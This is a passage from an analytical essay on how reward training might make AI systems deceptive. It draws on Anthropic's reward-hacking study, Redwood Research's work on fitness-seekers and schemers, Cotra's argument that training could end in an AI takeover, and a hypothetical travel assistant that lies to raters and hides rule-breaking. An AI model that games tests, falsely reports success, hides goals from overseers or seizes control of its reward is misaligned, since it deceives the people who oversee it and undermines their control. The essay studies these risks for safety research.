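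The first result is expected from the score gap, since cheating earned more than honest attempts. The sabotage needs a different explanation, because nothing in training rewarded it. It resembles the earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on faulty code became malicious in general. The Anthropic researchers also found that they could prevent most of the spread from cheating to general malice by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, and the tests still rewarded it, but it didn't become malicious in general. So two models can earn the same high score in the same way and still learn to behave very differently in other situations.

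The researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses and taught the model about cheating beforehand. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when training rewards cheating, but we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary training does so. After the researchers gave the model further safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted more independently. This is a reason not to judge such a model by how it behaves in chat.

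Two essays from 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describe the motives that this sort of training might produce. According to one, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write answers to known test cases directly into their programs, train on material reserved for testing, and play down problems with their work. The essay calls this misbehaviour "somewhat incoherent", but suggests that it increasingly resembles a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. It reports no new experiment, so its value lies in distinguishing motives that can produce the same score.

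Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the family. One kind of fitness-seeker wants high reward for its current task. Another wants each action to be reinforced, even at the expense of its other actions. A third wants developers to keep and deploy it, and will give up some reward for that. In the travel company, these would be an assistant that wants full marks for today's booking, one that wants credit for each message it sends, and one that wants the company to renew its contract.

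All of these could do about equally well in training, and so could a schemer or a collection of habits that happen to add up to a high score. Redwood Research says that other properties, which it calls "implicit priors", then determine which one developers get. Redwood thinks fitness-seeking has an advantage because it is a single simple goal that applies everywhere. A schemer's extra reasoning includes a rule about when to stop pursuing good scores, which may gradually disappear if it is never used in training.

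This raises again the questions about simplicity that were hard to settle for neural networks. One reader objected that training favours fitness-seeking over a patchwork only if it makes the network simpler, and the goal "do well in tests" is a very small part of what the network must learn to do well in them. An assistant that wants approval still has to learn fares, rules and managers' moods. Redwood Research itself considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. A defender can use the score gap to show that complete honesty is at a disadvantage without counting possible goals, but needs evidence about the training method's inductive bias to say what replaces it.

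### Closing the gap

The obvious remedy is for the company to tell its managers about the refund rules and mark the five answers again. Honesty then earns 100, and seeking approval has no advantage. Developers routinely correct labels like this, and in areas such as mathematics they can often check answers easily and conclusively.

Cotra considers several remedies of this kind in the *Appendices* published with her report on the blog Cold Takes. One is to have better-informed people judge how a model treats less-informed ones. Third-graders might question it while sixth-graders score its honesty, then sixth-graders question it while ninth-graders score it, and so on. The hope is that the model learns to be honest with everybody because someone better informed is always watching. She objects that a model as knowledgeable as Alex would realise that the series has to end somewhere. It could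 act as if the best available judges were scoring it, and exploit whatever those judges get wrong.

Another remedy is to use many kinds of raters so that their biases cancel out. Cotra accepts that uncertainty about who is judging could make Alex less manipulative in some cases. But nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, and Alex could also pick up clues about who its rater is. At the travel company, if half the managers think cheap tickets are refundable and half know they aren't, an assistant that can't tell which kind of manager it has gains nothing by lying. But if the false belief is common in one department, an assistant that recognises the department can still gain by lying to managers there.

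Cotra concludes that honesty can at best earn as much as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situations where the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more. Developers can meet this standard without correcting every mistake, by making dishonesty earn less than honesty on average.

Suppose an expert checks a random 20 per cent of answers and deducts nine points for each statement the assistant knew was false. On each of the five refund questions, lying has an 80 per cent chance of gaining one point and a 20 per cent chance of losing nine, so it loses one point on average. An honest assistant gets at least zero. If the expert checks 10 per cent of answers, lying averages zero points. At any higher rate, honesty scores better on average, even though most of the managers' mistakes go uncorrected.

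The calculation assumes that the expert recognises the falsehood and that the assistant can't predict which answers she will check. If either assumption fails, some lies will still raise the assistant's score. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising misbehaviour can reward subtler misbehaviour, because a system that loses points when caught learns which violations go unnoticed. An assistant might stop lying about refunds, which the expert understands, and start exaggerating the comfort of a hotel she has never visited.

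A sceptic may also doubt that a few points matter. The answer depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it favoured honesty to begin with. In a very rough model, honesty starts out 1,000 times as likely as approval-seeking, and each round of training multiplies the weight of each by its share of the available points. After n rounds, the odds in favour of honesty are:

1,000 × 0.95^n

The odds become even after about 135 rounds. After 300 rounds, approval-seeking is about 4,800 times as likely. In this model, a smaller gap in points delays the result but does not prevent it. If the managers corrected nearly all their mistakes, so that honesty earned 999 points out of 1,000, the odds would become even after about 6,900 rounds.

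Gradient descent adjusts a single assistant based on the answers it gives, rather than comparing the total scores of a population of honest and dishonest assistants. If the assistant never tells a manager that a cheap ticket is refundable, the extra point for doing so has no effect on it. Honesty could therefore survive if the assistant learned it first, as Carlsmith's remarks about when models acquire the concept might suggest.

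How well this protects the company depends on how rare the lapses are. In ten million training answers, 5 per cent of them about refunds, the assistant has 500,000 opportunities to lie for a point. If it does so once in 10,000 opportunities, it lies about 50 times, and training reinforces the lying each time. If it does so once in a billion, the chance of even one lie is about 1 in 2,000. The Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by giving their model a description of the cheats, so their result is little evidence of how long an honest model would take to find one by chance.

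Cotra doubts that an early or natural preference for honesty would last if a salient strategy consistently got more reward. She calls it "dangerous and brittle" to expect deep learning to be strong enough to produce a transformative model but weak in exactly the way that suits us. In the appendices, she describes evidence that would change her view. For example, researchers might correctly predict that a model that can recognise red, when rewarded for approaching red objects, would approach purple ones instead because purple is more natural for gradient descent. They would need many successes like this in different areas.

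That is a fair test of whether people understand how training fails to maximise reward. But it puts the burden of proof on the optimists, when both sides are predicting what training does. An optimist could ask Cotra to show that models which were honest before human feedback reliably become dishonest wherever the feedback is slightly wrong. The experiments by Wen and others provide some evidence of this for persuasion, and the frequent flattery of chatbots also supports her view, but neither shows that the slightest error in the feedback is enough to make a model dishonest.

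### Results and limits

Even if honesty were scored perfectly, a second source of conflict would remain. The company wants the assistant to save money and to follow its rules on discounts. An assistant that works hard to find low fares will keep meeting cases where the rules prevent a lower fare.

An online post from June 2025 builds on this point to argue that training AI not to scheme will be hard. It uses "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith does, for any covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Companies want AI that can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but only by acceptable means, such as obeying the law and leaving oversight in place. They can't list all the limits in advance, so the system has to extend the ones it has learned to new situations. The post predicts that almost any goal will sometimes conflict with such limits.

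The argument doesn't depend on counting goals, even though "almost any goal" sounds like the start of a count. The company has given its assistant a particular task, and that task will clearly sometimes conflict with the rule about discount codes, whether or not other tasks would too.

The post compares the AI to a stock trader whose boss tells him not to break the law. His bonus, promotion and standing in the firm all depend on profit, and the most profitable strategies are illegal. Under enough pressure, the trader learns to break the law in the ways least likely to be noticed. The boss could change this by making lawful conduct matter as much as profit, but that may be difficult.

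The post also argues that the two demands don't receive equal reinforcement. Difficult work constantly rewards whatever gets results, even after developers finish training a system, if it keeps learning from its tasks. The work itself doesn't reward respect for the limits, so somebody has to keep reinforcing it. The author thinks an early form of this explains why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes falsely claimed to have solved a task. Their training probably discouraged lying, but it encouraged completing tasks more strongly.

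Another example in the post shows that the system needn't start with hostile intentions. Developers train a model to write market reports, using readers who reward reports they find insightful and a detector that penalises invented data. The readers favour precise figures and confident forecasts, and the detector catches only impossible numbers, so the model learns to produce plausible statistics with references that don't quite support them. Each report passes the detector but violates the limit the developers meant it to enforce.

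A recent release decision shows the conflict between the two demands. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after internal tests found it better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to its authorised scope and explaining what it had done.

An assistant can break a limit without deceiving anyone, for example by using the improper code and writing "I used another firm's discount" in its summary. It has a reason to leave this out only if disclosing it would lead to a worse result for the assistant, for instance because the manager would cancel the booking. The argument from limits therefore predicts deception when three conditions hold: the limit stands in the way of a better result, the system is willing to cross it, and an overseer who knew would stop or penalise the system. Most companies will meet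 the last condition, since they supervise their systems to stop them crossing limits.

### When the system wants to respect the limits

The trader in the story wants profit and treats the law as an obstacle. Many real traders don't see the law that way, and some would turn down an untraceable illegal trade because they want to earn money honestly. A system might be like these traders, or like the assistant that wants only the cheapest acceptable trip, and then the conflict disappears.

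The argument doesn't show that training can't produce this goal. Developers can choose to reward results only when the system has respected the limits, which combines the two demands into one standard. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, was better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. This is the company's account of its own tests, but it suggests that respect for limits can improve from one model to the next as well as decline.

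The defender has to explain why a system that cares about the limits would still cross them. One possibility is that it doesn't care enough. Suppose the assistant values each dollar saved at one point and counts misleading its manager as a loss of 150 points. The code takes a third off the fare. On a $300 fare that saves $100, so the assistant doesn't use the code. On a $900 fare it saves $300, so the assistant uses the code and doesn't tell its manager. The assistant's behavior changes at a fare of $450, so a company that tested it only on cheaper flights would conclude that it was honest.

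The limits may also be narrower than the company intended, which is the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem again. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a system that values both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, its search for profit will probably turn up schemes that it considers honest and we don't.

The number of schemes the assistant considers matters a great deal. Suppose its idea of honesty wrongly passes one in every 1,000 profitable but dishonest schemes. If it considers ten such schemes, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that it regards as honest. If it considers 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent. The ability that Soares emphasises therefore raises the chance, because a better problem-solver examines more schemes. But these figures assume that the mistakes are scattered at random. The assistant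 might reject all 5,000 schemes if it has firmly grasped the idea "would my manager mind if she knew?", or accept hundreds if it has missed it.

Both possibilities still need a weak version of the misalignment premise. The assistant may share most of the company's goals and sincerely dislike deception. It need only care too little about the limits, or understand them too narrowly, in some cases where crossing them would help and telling the manager would spoil the result. Developers can investigate this by raising the stakes and looking for the point at which the system crosses the limits, which isn't possible for a claim about the whole space of goals.

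### How much deception to expect

The argument from rater error is that a system will deceive where the people who score it make mistakes that it can foresee. More ambitious versions of this prediction are less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the managers make such mistakes, and a 70 per cent chance that training then leads the assistant to exploit them knowingly. The chance of some deception is then 63 per cent. If there is an even chance that such an assistant acquires a general desire for approval, instead of a few dishonest habits, the chance of that desire is about 32 per cent. If one in ten assistants with that desire develops a lasting aim that it hides from the company, the chance of a hidden aim is about 3 per cent.

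These figures are invented, and a pessimist could choose higher ones, but she would need a reason for each. The difference in score between approval-seeking (100) and honesty (95) is relevant mainly to the first two figures. The argument from limits doesn't yield a single figure either, because the chance of deception rises with the value of the result and falls with the strength and breadth of the limits. That chance might be close to zero for a short domestic flight and high for a contract worth millions.

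Cotra fears that the strategy behind the lies will continue after Magma puts Alex to work. Once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow, the best way to keep earning reward may be to seize permanent control of the reward. Under her three assumptions, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. She says that if models only told white lies and exploited small biases, this wouldn't necessarily be an existential threat, since employees and advertisers do the same.

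That conclusion requires Alex to pursue reward on a scale its training never involved. But Redwood Research points out that many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy, and that a copy which wants reward for its own task would readily report another copy's misbehaviour to get it. An assistant that cares only about today's booking has no use for a conspiracy that would benefit it next year. It could hardly take over a company during one booking, but an assistant that treated its whole period of service as a single task would have more time and more to gain.

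Fitness-seekers are also easier to notice. Redwood Research imagines developers truthfully offering a model full control over its own reward inside a sealed system. A model that wants immediate reward has strong reason to accept if it believes them. A schemer has a reason to decline, because accepting would reveal its motives and lose it later opportunities. The assistant that wants the company to keep using it might also decline, so the offer doesn't separate all fitness-seekers from schemers.

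Short-term motives may become long-term. Redwood Research suggests that a single copy of a model, given an unusually ambitious task or led to reflect on what it wants, could adopt a long-term goal and pass it to other copies through shared notes and memory. Developers might also produce hidden aims by accident. If they keep penalising the misbehaviour they can see, the systems that remain may be those that care most about avoiding detection. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative. It describes how an assistant that at first wanted high scores could come to hide a goal for years, but a defender who relies on it needs evidence about how motives change over time. Neither the score gap nor the conflict with limits provides that evidence.
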